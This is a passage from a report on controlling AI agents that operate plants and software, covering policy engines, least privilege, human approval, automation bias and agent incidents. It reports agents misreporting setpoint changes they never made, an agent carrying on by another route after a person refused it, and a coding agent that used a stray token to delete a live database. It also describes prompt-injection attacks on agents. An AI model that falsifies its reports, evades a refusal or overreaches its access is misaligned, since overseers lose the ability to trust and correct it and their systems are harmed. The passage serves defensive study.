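Those models are now old, and newer ones may read drawings much better. Still, there is little reason to use an LLM to compare two numbers, such as 267 and 160. An LLM may be more useful for finding the applicable rule, which an engineer can then confirm and ordinary software can apply every time.

If the solver takes its inputs from the assistant, it has the same weakness as the model checker in the gripper example. If the pump weighs 30 kN but the assistant misread the data sheet as 20 kN, the solver would repeat the calculation correctly with the wrong load and pass a beam with a true stress of 200 MPa. The works can avoid this by having an engineer enter the load directly from the data sheet.

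## Tests of access controls on AI agents

Engineers can test a finished control program before they install it, but an agent decides what to do while it works. If the agent at the water works is asked to steady the level in a tank, it might read a trend, search the manuals or request a new inflow, and nobody knows beforehand which it will choose. Access controls limit what the agent can reach regardless of which action it chooses.

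### Telling an agent and stopping it

The easiest way to limit an agent is to state the limit in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every task. The works could add "never change a setpoint without approval", where a setpoint is the value that a controller tries to hold, such as an inflow. The agent would probably comply most of the time. But the model receives this instruction as text, alongside the manuals, the notes and the operator's request, and if it misreads the instruction, the command goes through. If the agent's account has no permission to write setpoints, the control system rejects the command even when the model misreads the instruction.

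Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, says in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that a system prompt can describe a boundary but "cannot enforce one." A 2026 security standard from the software security organisation OWASP, cited in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026), likewise calls for application logic or a policy engine, never the model, to enforce access decisions.

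*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested defences on ASB, a benchmark in which text planted in an agent's data is meant to make the agent misuse its tools. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 70.3% of the time. Three defences that only reworded the prompt, including one that told the agent to disregard every command except the user's, did little to reduce this rate. Permission rules outside the model reduced it to 3.9%.

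Instructions are still worth writing, because an agent that has been told its limits wastes less time running into them. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, gave four models ordinary office tasks. The agents could see a list of their permitted tools, and they tried an unlisted one only once in 388 runs.

### Keeping the plant out of reach

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that answers questions about alarm histories needs to read a database, so the plant can give it a read-only account. The database then rejects any attempt by the assistant to change a record, even to correct an error.

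Credentials can be limited in time as well as scope. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype for managing cloud computers that issues a temporary credential for each approved action. The credential covers only that action and expires when the action finishes. A password left in an old handover note would do much less damage if it had expired the same evening.

If the agent writes and runs its own code, the plant can isolate it in an environment such as a separate virtual machine that holds copies of the files and no plant passwords, so that a faulty script can ruin only the copies. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) argue in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that isolation is often too coarse, because blocking all external email or all sensitive files also blocks legitimate work. A list of allowed network addresses is a little more selective.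 For example, a firewall could let the agent contact only the manuals server and the model's supplier.

CISA's preferred one-way link for plant data can be a physical device, usually called a data diode. It has a transmitter on the plant side and a receiver on the office side, with no return path that a software change could open. Because the office cannot acknowledge messages or request missing ones, the plant has to repeat its readings or accept gaps. The agent can still advise on the inflow but cannot set it.

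An agent that must set the inflow needs a finer access control, such as a policy engine. This is software that decides whether each tool call (a request to use a particular function with particular values) may run.

### One setpoint change through a policy engine

Suppose the inflow to the north tank is 70 cubic metres an hour and the agent asks for 85. The engine at the works has this rule:

```
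WHEN an agent asks to set a tank inflow

REFUSE unless all of these hold:
  identity   the caller is the tank assistant's own account
  target     the tank is the north tank
  range      the new value is from 20 to 100 m³/h
  total      changes in the past hour add up to 20 m³/h or less
  mode       the plant is in automatic, with no maintenance open
  people     nobody has set this inflow by hand in the past 30 minutes

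ASK the shift operator if:
  step       the change is more than 10 m³/h, and
  approval   the operator has not approved this value
             in the past 15 minutes

OTHERWISE allow: write the value, read it back, record the call

If no rule covers a call, or a check cannot finish: REFUSE
```

The request passes the first six checks. The change of 15 is more than 10 and no approval is on file, so the engine escalates the request to the shift operator. The operator approves 85. The engine then runs every check again, because the plant may have changed. If a fitter has just switched the pumps to manual, the engine rejects the request despite the approval. Otherwise, it writes 85 and reads the value back from the controller.

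The engine would have allowed a request for 75 and refused one for 120, both without asking the operator. The hourly total is included because several small changes, each reasonable alone, can add up to a change that is too large.

The action limit in the PLC still caps the inflow at 100, even if the engine's range is wrong. The engine is useful because the PLC cannot check who sent a request or whether anyone approved it.

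Palumbo and colleagues write such rules in Datalog, a logic language in which every query on a finite set of facts has a definite answer. Their one-line approval rule denies a protected call if no approval exists, and a denial overrides any rule that would allow the call. Datalog can also follow a chain of causes, so another rule can block a message to an outsider if the message depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data, even through several intermediate steps. In tests with planted instructions, their engine was about as secure as an established method that tracks information flow, and it let the agent complete substantially more of its tasks.

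### Fourteen runs on a working plant

The test most similar to the water works case used a plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let LLM agents change the plant's setpoints through a safety layer much like the rule above. The layer checks whether the run allows that setpoint, whether the value is in range, whether a person has recently written a value to the plant, and whether the change respects limits on step size, hourly and cumulative change, and waiting time. It then writes the value, reads it back and records the command.

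In eight runs the agent had to raise the dew point (a measure of humidity) of the air leaving the chamber, and in six it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C. The agent could change only one setpoint in each run. The researchers did not tell it which one or what the setpoint's limits were, so it had to learn both from refusals.

The layer refused 25 of the agents' 61 commands. Fifteen of those named a setpoint that was not allowed in that run, nine would have exceeded the cumulative limit and one the limit on a single step. The agents still brought the plant into its target band in 12 of the 14 runs, and every setpoint change went through the layer.

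Eleven of the 25 refused commands concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation advises adjusting together with the setpoint that the agent could change in the temperature runs. Some of those eleven may have been sensible, so the 25 refusals did not necessarily prevent 25 accidents. Joo and Kim conclude that an agent tries to change every setpoint that its knowledge connects to the goal, which suggests that a better-informed agent needs firm limits just as much. Understandably, they made no runs without the layer, so nobody knows what the refused commands would have done.

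The limits also restricted useful work. The cumulative limit of 3 °C on changes to the supply-air setpoint allowed the chamber to warm by only 0.45 to 0.6 °C, because each degree on the setpoint warms the chamber by 0.15 to 0.2 °C. The agent could reach the target band, which began at a rise of 0.3 °C, but could barely reach the 0.6 °C it had to aim for. In one unsuccessful run, the agent kept requesting more than the limit allowed, and the layer ended the run after five refusals in a row. In the other, the agent sent no command for three hours.

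The agents' own reports were unreliable. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes that they had not made. One agent sent nothing for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes during that time, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back. Operators should therefore use the engine's record, not the agent's summary, to check what an agent has done.

### Household hazards and hijacked agents

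Benchmarks can include actions too dangerous to try in a real industrial plant. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. One rule applies when a household robot is about to pour. It stops the robot unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, so the robot may water a houseplant but not pour water on a laptop. This rule alone covered 96 of the benchmark's 250 hazardous cases.

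The rules cut the robot's completion rate on hazardous tasks from as much as 79%, depending on the type of hazard, to zero in all ten types. Its success rate on safe tasks also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. The result therefore shows that the rule language can express those hazards, but an engineer at a new plant would first have to identify them.

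The results for an agent that writes code are less clear-cut. The paper's figures add up to 422 programs that the agent tried to run in response to risky instructions, of which the rules flagged 333. Of the 89 unflagged programs, 58 were in two categories where the agent had not written the fault it was asked for. Excluding those 58, the rules caught about 91%. People who inspected the 333 flagged programs let 58 of them run as harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm, even though every request in the test was risky.

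Shi and colleagues tested a different problem, in which someone hijacks an agent through planted text. Their system, Progent, has an LLM write a short list of permitted tool calls from the user's request, and ordinary software blocks all other calls. As the agent learns more, the LLM may propose new rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would permit anything that the old ones did not. Rules that would permit nothing new take effect at once, and any others need approval. At the works, an agent that starts with permission to read alarms could not gain permission to write setpoints merely because a maintenance note contained an instruction to do so.

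Tests of Progent, an access control system for AI agents, used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent and every request for wider permissions approved automatically, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed those changes and the initial rules. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones resist such attacks better without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

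These figures depend partly on how well the model resists attacks. Tiffany and colleagues excluded this factor by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent completely, and checked whether the rules permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Their engine, Sapien, generates rules for each task that depend on what has already happened. For example, if a user asks to refund last week's payer, the agent must first look up the payment and can then send only that amount, and only to that person.

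On AgentDojo, Sapien's rules excluded 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for a plain list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and more than 600 tools, Sapien excluded 65% of 212 attacks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the plain list excluded 32%. The Toolathlon attacks targeted tools that the task needed, so a list of permitted tools could rarely block them. Progent let 1% of attacks succeed, but on a much easier test than the one on which Sapien excluded 93%.

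Agents under strict rules can complete almost as many tasks as unrestricted agents. Sapien's agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than unrestricted agents, and on Toolathlon they came within 4% of the unrestricted success rate. The plain list has simpler rules but did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon, because it must permit a tool completely or not at all, and the LLM that wrote it often withheld a risky tool that the task needed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a case in which simple checks raised the success rate by blocking calls that would have silently corrupted records the agent needed later.

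An agent can often recover from a refusal if the engine gives a reason. On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of Sapien's refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 31% of refused calls led to a permitted one, mostly because the refused call was the task itself and had no substitute.

### Comparing a request with the live plant

Rules about names and ranges can allow a request that makes no sense under current conditions. He and Yu's prototype therefore also requires the agent to give a reason with each request, and the software compares that reason with live measurements. If the agent asks to shut down a computer because of high processor load, but the load is 15%, the software refuses. At the works, the same check would refuse a request for more inflow to a tank if the agent said the tank was nearly empty but the gauge read 80%.

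He and Yu sent 10,000 simulated requests through the prototype, 2,500 of them unsafe. Fixed rules stopped 93% of the unsafe requests, and the comparison with live measurements stopped the remaining 7%. Because none of the 2,500 got through, the true miss rate for requests of the same kind is probably below about 0.12%. But the researchers created both the requests and the system, and real mistakes may not resemble the simulated ones. He and Yu don't report false alarms separately, although they say that all 7,500 harmless requests ran.

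A stuck level sensor would defeat this check as well, if the agent and the software both rely on it.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested checks of this general type on 2,975 recorded tool calls. The software made the same decisions whether it checked each call as if live or went through the finished record. A plant can therefore try out a new rule on last month's calls before switching it on, although a recording cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

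### Delays of milliseconds and minutes

The delay depends mainly on whether the engine has to consult a language model. The table adds two systems to those above. *AgentWall* (2026) applies fixed rules to agents on a personal computer, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a language model review an airline service agent's tool calls.

| System | What it does before an action runs | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
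| *AgentWall* | Compares the call with fixed rules | 0.2 ms per decision, on average |
| Wang and colleagues | Checks the conditions of a rule | 1.1 to 2.8 ms per check, on average |
| He and Yu | Reads live state, applies rules, checks the reason, records the result | 12.4 ms per request, median |
| *PolicyGuard* | Asks a language model to review the call | 13.0 to 44.8 s per task, on average |
| Tiffany and colleagues, long tasks | Has a language model write rules for the task, then checks each call | 131 s per task, on average |

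Writing the rules took 148 seconds per task and accounts for nearly all of Sapien's delay. The total is lower because agents with rules took fewer steps. *SARC* (2026) calls a check that needs another LLM call "structurally suspect" because it adds delay and is as unpredictable as the agent it is supposed to limit.

A delay of a few milliseconds doesn't matter for an inflow that changes once an hour. A two-minute delay might be acceptable at the start of a shift, but not when a tank is about to overflow. A plant with ten setpoints can avoid the longer delay by having an engineer write the rules once, because a pump's safe range doesn't change from day to day. Office assistants need new rules for each request because the requests differ.

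### Wrong rules and permitted mistakes

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on rules that people can easily get wrong, and the engine enforces a rule even if it is badly written. LLMs also make mistakes when writing rules. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write them, it turned a guideline against pouring liquids dangerously into a ban on all pouring, including watering houseplants. Its rule to protect system files covered only files like those in the examples. The generated rules still stopped 87% of risky programs. For the robot, Wang and colleagues report that the rules stopped 95.56% of hazards, but they also report a recall of 70.96%, which would mean that the rules missed 29%. Until this difference is explained, the lower figure is the safer one for buyers to use.

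Small errors in names can also make rules fail. One of Sapien's rules expected "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury", so it blocked a legitimate booking. Another rule named a parameter that did not exist, which left the real one without a limit. The works could catch such errors by having the engine reject any rule that mentions an unknown tag.

A safety limit can also block normal operation if it is set at the value the process needs. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had an LLM propose setpoints every five minutes for a simulated distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling. A gate tested each proposal against nine limits on a copy of the simulation. It corrected 318 harmful proposals, but 534 of its 590 interventions arose because the required operating value was on a safety limit, so the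 gate blocked normal operation as well as mistakes. If the works wants to hold its tank at 3.5 m, a rule that refuses anything above 3.5 m will interfere constantly, and the works has to move either the target or the limit.

Tests of the rules can find some of these faults. *AgentWall* includes a short list of calls with the expected answer for each. In one test, the engine blocked a call to delete a temporary folder instead of asking the user. The error was on the safe side, but somebody had misunderstood what the rules would do. Assaraf's team also tries to reach the same forbidden result in several ways, and counts a test as passed only if nothing outside changes and the engine fully records the attempt.

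Like any monitor, a policy engine judges only the actions that pass through it.

Even a permitted action can do harm. Shi and colleagues exclude from their claims any attack that needs only the permissions the task requires. In Tiffany and colleagues' long tasks, 84% of the attacks the rules permitted depended on meaning, usually the content of something the agent was allowed to write, such as a false figure in a report. At the works, the agent might request 75 cubic metres an hour instead of the correct 65 because it has overlooked that the well supplying the tank is due for disinfection. The engine would allow the request because the account, tank, range and plant mode are all in order and the change is too small to need approval.

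## Experiments on human review and approval

The policy engine at the water works needs the shift operator's approval before it makes a large change to the inflow. This protects the tank only if the operator recognises a bad request. Several recent experiments measure how often people accept wrong advice from a machine, and how their attention falls as the number of requests grows.

### What a reviewer needs

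Engineers relied on procedural checks long before AI. Every check in the table needs time, information, competence and the authority to refuse, but each depends most on one of these.

| Check | What people do | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Independent design review | An engineer who did not produce the design checks its assumptions and repeats the critical calculations | Information: the original data, not just the finished calculation |
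| Two-person approval | Two people must agree before a hazardous step, such as bypassing a trip | Authority: the second person can refuse after the first has agreed |
| Management of change | The plant assesses any change to equipment, software or limits before making it | Time: the assessment finishes before the change happens |
| Code review | A programmer reads a colleague's change before it joins the shared program | Time: changes arrive no faster than people can read them |
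| Sign-off by a licensed engineer | The engineer takes professional responsibility for the finished design | Competence: the engineer knows this kind of work |

Suppose the assistant asks to raise the fill pump's stop level from 3.5 m to 3.8 m. The reviewer needs to know how long the valve takes to close, how large the sensor's error can be, and why both matter. The reviewer must also be able to refuse when the manager wants a full tank by morning. If a proper review takes six minutes, 80 such requests would fill an eight-hour shift.

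Professional rules on sign-off predate LLMs. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States forbids engineers from signing plans on subjects in which they lack competence, or plans that others prepared outside their direction and control. On a plain reading, an engineer who signs an AI-written calculation is as responsible for it as for one written by a trainee. It is less clear how much an engineer must do to "direct and control" an AI system, but seeing only the finished drawing is hardly enough.

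### Accepting wrong advice

Much of the early research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs, was on aviation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in aviation and similar monitoring work overlooked problems that the automation failed to flag and followed its incorrect advice.

At the works, the assistant might recommend adding 2 kg of chlorine an hour to a flow of 200 cubic metres an hour. The target dose is 1 milligram per litre, which is 1 gram per cubic metre, so the correct rate is 200 grams an hour. An operator who sees "2 kg" first may well approve the tenfold overdose because it looks like an ordinary number.

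*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 breast X-rays with the help of AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

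Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

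People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Both groups rejected correct AI advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice, which the public did in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. If a plant trains its operators only to distrust the assistant, they could ignore a correct overflow warning.

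Results probably vary partly because the studies use different kinds of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. The radiologists are an exception, so a plant should not assume that its engineers are immune to it.

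The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. Operators may likewise be less likely to refuse a wrong setpoint if they can approve it with one click but have to fill in a form to refuse it.

Programmers seem to have similar trouble with difficult material. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted or rejected a proposed code revision. Labelling the author as human or AI had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Labelling a program "AI-generated" may therefore help less than making it short enough to check.

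Developers' own accounts suggest more caution. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes. If some doubt remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, and 19.4% a human-written one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey, found that reviewers were less ready to accept AI-written revisions than human-written ones, even when the revisions passed automated tests. The difference was largest for changes meant to reorganise code without altering its behaviour.

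People's survey answers may differ from what they do. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers observed 14 developers working with AI assistants. Most said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, but none mentioned security in their first request, and only two noticed unstated security problems without being prompted. People also misjudge their work without AI. In the programming tasks in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), nobody produced fully secure code with or without an assistant, yet most participants in both groups were confident that they had.

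There is much less evidence about engineers and plant operators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant to measure how much four levels of support helped, the highest of which included AI advice. Each group had 23 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. *DUCTILE* (2026) tried AI agents on engineering analysis with two engineers and warns against generalising from them. A works that wants to know how often its own operators would approve the chlorine overdose will have to test them.

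### When approval becomes a habit

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a long time asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of these requests according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

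A high approval rate does not by itself prove that reviewers are careless, because if 99 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99. Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires showing them a request they should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would refuse a dangerous permission request. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, but approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

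The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so careful engineers at their own plant might do better. The fall from 17% to 5% may have more than one cause, because testers who clicked through requests quickly would have reached 50 requests sooner. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% is so low that a plant should not rely on human approval without testing the people who give it.

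Records of real work suggest a similar decline over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the reviewers' earliest and latest tenths of experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. The proposed changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. Higher approval would be justified if the agents' code had improved, but this explanation is less likely because the rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar. However, the researchers did not count the errors that reviewers missed.

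Many users stop answering approval requests altogether. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched the requests off or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust.

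Poorly written requests make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. For the same reason, a request at the works should read "raise the tank's stop level from 3.5 m to 3.8 m", not "write 3800 to register 412".

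### A company that doubled its output

When AI helps people write code faster, reviewers may not be able to keep up. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized company and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling, within a year, the number of changes merged into the shared code per engineer. The company reached the target in the tenth month.

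| Measure | Before | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that reviewers approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share of proposed changes merged | 91% | 85% |

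The number of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. The share of changes with no human review rose from about 11% in the early period to about 32% by the end. Because the total also grew, the number of unreviewed changes increased about ninefold.

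AI-written changes were as likely to receive a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Reviewers therefore do not seem to have singled out AI-written changes for less attention, but there were too few people for the amount of work.

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because something went wrong. At this company, the estimated number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times over the study. The share of changes that were reverts still fell slightly, because the number of changes rose faster, by about 1.8 times.

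A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault. Developers who read less of the code may find faults later or not at all. He and colleagues point out that reverts miss undiscovered defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, and that the company may have attached its "created by AI" label mainly to safer changes. They found no sign that developers opened more bug fixes in the 14 days after merging an AI-written change, but that check leaves out fixes by colleagues and any fault found later. The merge rate is no better evidence of quality, because the standard for merging may have become more lenient.

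He et al. interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out a downside. Control engineers have a further reason for caution, because restoring the previous day's PLC program takes a few minutes but does not reverse physical effects such as water draining from a tank.

Other projects have kept more of their human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost no changes without review, whoever wrote them. Across the 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. However, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the changes people made with AI in its open-source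 sample closed without explicit review.

Projects that skip some reviews seem to choose which ones by risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% for reorganised code and 25% for bug fixes. Skipping review of test changes may be sensible for a website, but the works should not do it. If an agent weakens the test for a stuck level sensor and nobody reads the change, every later program will pass that test more easily.

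### Approving a program for the PLC

*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* describes a chat assistant for Mitsubishi Electric controllers that requires an engineer's confirmation before a program goes to the PLC. The assistant uses information about one plant's signals, device names, modules and existing programs. The confirmation step belongs to the last of its four levels. At the first level, the assistant only gives advice. At the second, it writes code when the engineer asks for it, and at the third, the engineer starts a compilation and receives any error messages.

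The developers demonstrated this on a small sorting machine that moves chrome, red and black metal discs along a belt and can put inserts into them. The engineer asked for a sequence of five discs, compiled the program and asked whether a black disc could also receive an insert. The engineer then recompiled the program, sent it to the PLC, chose to clear the PLC's stored values and started the machine.

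This demonstration shows that the process from chat to running machine works on one plant. The developers did not measure how many programs were correct or compare the assistant with one that lacked the plant's details. They also did not give an engineer a faulty program to see whether the approval step would stop it. They plan a quantitative evaluation, and they say it takes tests with real controller hardware or expert review to judge whether programs work correctly, because a program can compile and still not do what it should.

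The last result the engineer saw before deployment was that the program had compiled. A program can compile and still move equipment at the wrong moment, as with the gripper that lifts too soon. A better approval screen would help the engineer judge the new program by showing which outputs it changes, how it behaved in a simulator and how to restore the old version.

In the demonstration, the signal lists and device names given to the model did not describe the machine's layout, so an engineer had to explain where the discs were stored and in what order they passed the cylinders. An engineer who can explain this is also well placed to notice when a program would push a disc into the wrong box.

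### Making review catch more

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask users less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to do this. Users can approve a whole plan instead of each step, or the software can automatically allow anything inside an isolated environment or ask only about risky actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but users evidently read the plans.

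If the policy engine at the works allowed small inflow changes by itself, the operator might receive 8 requests in a shift instead of 80, which would take 48 minutes at six minutes each. But the software that selects requests for the operator can also miss things. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier test described by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The company does not regard it as a replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Adding a human reviewer after such a check may also help less than expected, since the paid testers stopped only six commands that the software had allowed.

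*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians whose AI system gave no advice when it was uncertain. Withholding this advice reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more conditions that were present (false negatives). An operator at the works might similarly take the assistant's silence to mean that the tank is fine, so the screen should show that the assistant has no answer.

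The works can measure whether operators still catch errors by planting some. It could add 20 requests that it knows are wrong to a month's ordinary ones. If the operators refuse 15 of them, the estimated catch rate is 75%, though with so few requests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The software must discard the planted requests even if somebody approves them. Anthropic's experiment showed that planted errors can measure attention, but it did not test whether planting them regularly keeps people alert.

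Another remedy is to have reviewers form a view before they see the AI's. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs, some of them starting from a review by ChatGPT. Those who started from its review kept 89% of the issues it had raised and looked mainly at the places it had pointed out. They found no more high-severity problems than developers who worked without it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) describes an experiment with 290 people that compared two kinds of AI decision support. One gave a recommendation, and the other helped people weigh possible answers. Overall performance was the same, but people who received recommendations settled for less evidence and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible to these effects as novices.

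Writing down an answer first does not remove the problem. The pathologists had already made their own estimates when they abandoned 38 correct judgements. People may also dislike working this way. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred to get the AI's review at the start rather than on request, though this depended on how well they knew the code. A plant that wants its engineers to form their own judgement before seeing the AI's will probably have to require it.

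When a recommendation is a number, the operator can calculate it before reading the assistant's answer. An operator who multiplies 200 cubic metres by 1 gram per cubic metre gets 0.2 kg, and will see that a recommended 2 kg is ten times too much. This takes less than a minute, but it is an independent check only if the operator reads the flow from the meter and not from the assistant's summary. Similarly, in a survey of programmers by Rahman and colleagues, 55.2% counted working through the critical cases themselves as sufficient evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. The survey did not measure how many errors this catches.

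### Responsibility without control

A serious objection to relying on human approval is that it can shift the blame without reducing the danger. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a person may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes their attention and confidence. If a water treatment plant gives an operator 80 requests and 20 seconds to review each, the operator may approve one that adds too much of a chemical to the town's water. The operator's name will be on the approval record, even though the manager who set the pace made the error likely.

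The operator also needs to know that a refusal will stay in effect. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then continued by another method, and the person could not tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. At a plant, software outside the agent has to enforce a refusal, for example by locking the setpoint until the operator releases it.

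If the works cannot give the operator enough time, information and authority, it should not count the operator's approval as a guardrail. A fixed limit on the dosing pump would be better, and safety engineering usually ranks design measures like this above procedures.

Still, people often have knowledge that the software lacks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short programs with planted bugs. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run. For bugs that only somebody familiar with the field would recognise, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the broken convention was. One program scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both flying hours and cycles had reached their limits. The convention is to do it when either has, and an aircraft engineer would probably spot the mistake.

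Each experiment used only five programs, so the percentages are rough. The example also suggests that the engineer's knowledge can be reused, because once the engineer has written down the maintenance rule, an ordinary test can apply it to every later program. Similarly, once someone at the works enters the well's disinfection date in a calendar the policy engine can read, the engine can block any increase in inflow that day, even if the operator is busy.

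## Incident reports, operating records and surveys

Incident reports describe unplanned errors on systems that people were relying on, unlike experiments, which measure how people and software cope with errors that researchers planted. They often show that guardrails a company thought it had were not working. Most of the well-documented cases below come from software companies, whose agents can delete or publish things within seconds.

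### A database gone in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations and payments. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gave the founder's account about 30 hours later. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gave the account of Railway, the company that hosts the database.

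The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When some login details didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web addresses, but it gave full control of the account. One request deleted the live data, which Crane says took nine seconds.

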